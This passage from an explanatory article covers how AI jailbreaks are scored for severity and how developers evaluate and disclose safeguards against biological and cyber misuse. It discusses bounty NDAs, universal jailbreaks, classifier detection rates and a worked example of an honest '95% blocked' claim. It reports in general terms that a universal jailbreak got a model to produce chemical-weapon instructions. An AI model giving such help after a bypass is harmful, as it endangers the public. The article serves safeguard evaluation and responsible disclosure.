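score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak works on, and fidelity measures the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The formula has no term for what attackers could already do. A jailbreak that got models to find Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021 if it worked on the same share of models and the output was of the same quality.

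### What a severity rating leaves out

None of these scores depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems without asking anyone. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft similarly judges a jailbreak more by its consequences, such as unauthorized access, than by its technique.

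The security industry has made this mistake before. Its standard severity score for software flaws, CVSS, doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency eventually stopped using it to set deadlines for fixes and adopted a decision procedure that includes more context. The newsletter's author acknowledges a bias, because he is a founding member of a project developing a rival scale for AI. The criticism is still sound, and a developer that knows where its model is running could add this context itself.

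The scales also apply to techniques, while a detection rate is measured over individual requests. If a classifier misses 500 requests in a test, those requests might use 500 unrelated techniques or a single reused jailbreak. To support premise 5, testers would have to group the misses by technique, rate each group, and estimate how likely a real attacker is to find it.

### GovAI's proposals for biology

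The cyber scales rate jailbreaks after somebody has found them. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a technical report called *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It covers what developers should publish whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak, and makes seven recommendations under four principles.

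| Principle | Recommendations | What developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1–2 | Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts; report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do |
| The deployment environment | 3 | Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model, not once per model |
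| Safeguards that change | 4–5 | Specify how requirements get stricter as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse; report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates |
| Legitimate science | 6–7 | Give vetted researchers trusted access, and add other oversight if this relaxes the model's restrictions |

These disclosures would help readers check most of the five premises. Results for each risk category would show whether a classifier that does well overall does badly on the most dangerous requests. Reporting how well the model performs after a bypass matters because some jailbreaks make its answers much less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found in their tests.

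An earlier standard, STREAM, sets out how developers should report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts. A reader needs both kinds of report, because a 5% miss rate is less worrying if the model can't give much dangerous help.

GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Its report outlines a preliminary framework for testing the whole system and suggests combining the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different threat actors. Levels tied to specific attackers are clearly better than one overall grade. But a combined level could hide a weak component, so developers should publish the separate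 results alongside it.

### How much to disclose

Developers disclose very different amounts about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what four companies had published about their biology safeguards. It finds that OpenAI and Anthropic gave decent evidence of robustness, but not a full safety case, which is a complete argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that developers also give little detail about their tests of what models can do. Developers may withhold details to avoid helping attackers, but Epoch AI doubts that this is the only reason.

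The case for secrecy is strongest for working jailbreaks. Until the developer fixes the flaw, anyone who reads about the jailbreak can use it, and it may work on other companies' models too. The public can learn almost as much from a summary as from the exact wording.

Secrecy also protects tests from contamination. SecureBio puts marker strings in its evaluations to help detect leaks, withholds the solutions to its private tests, and gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train for particular tasks. A developer could also argue that publishing a low detection rate helps attackers choose which system to try first.

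Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the best case for disclosure, arguing that developers grade jailbreaks of their own products, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to understate the severity. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. A researcher bound by one of these agreements may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

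Both have dealt with the problem directly. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply.

These agreements can also weaken the evidence from a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone who was interested in an OpenAI biology bounty but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. One comment isn't much evidence, but if many skilled people stay away for this reason, a bounty in which no one finds a jailbreak is weaker evidence that the classifier is robust.

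Developers should publish the detection rate and false-positive rate at their chosen threshold, because the arguments for secrecy apply much less to these rates than to other information. The rates are much more useful to a reader than the threshold itself, say 0.7, and an attacker can't do much with them. They might point an attacker towards the weakest system, but trying several systems is cheap, as FAR.AI's search costs for Grok and Gemini suggest.

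For test sets, they can publish the labelling rules, the number of items in each category and a few mild examples, and let an independent evaluator check the rest. Gray Swan is more open with its public tracker and lets others reuse the results. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest.

Failures are harder to disclose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, warn every affected company and publish statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long fixes take. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Anthropic already does part of this for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Researchers can report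 jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

The plan is weakest for jailbreaks that have no quick fix, and the lack of one is among Anthropic's reasons for raising a severity level. A fixed delay may end while the attack still works, but a delay that lasts until the fix lets a company prevent publication by never fixing the flaw. An independent clearinghouse could extend the delay in the few cases that need it and publish the number of extensions, so that companies couldn't use extensions unnoticed.

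### Rewriting "blocks 95% of attacks"

A claim can quickly lose its conditions. In the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, FAR.AI writes that "this method found no universal jailbreaks" in two models. The subheading says that those models "did not fail once", although the test counted only universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic claims that a new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, independently verified that figure. Anthropic wrote only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

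Suppose a company wants to claim that its chatbot "blocks 95% of attacks". A version that readers could check might look like this, with every detail invented:

> From 1 to 12 September 2026, 40 paid red-teamers attacked version 3.2 of our chatbot through the interface that customers use. All had jailbreaking experience and could see the chatbot's answers and refusals, but not the classifier's scores or weights. They tried to get help with 20 malware tasks, and each red-teamer could send up to 500 prompts per task. The classifier blocked 95% of the 61,000 prompts that outside reviewers labelled as harmful. At the same threshold, it blocked 0.2% of 5,000 harmless conversations from August. At least one red-teamer got a usable answer for 7 of the 20 tasks.

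The original 95% is still there, but readers can now see that persistent attackers succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Whether that is tolerable depends on what someone could do with the seven answers, so the company should also publish a severity rating for each jailbreak that produced them.

A headline is too short for all this, but it could still read: "Classifier blocked 95% of prompts from 40 paid attackers, who succeeded on 7 of 20 malware tasks; 0.2% false alarms (version 3.2, September 2026)."
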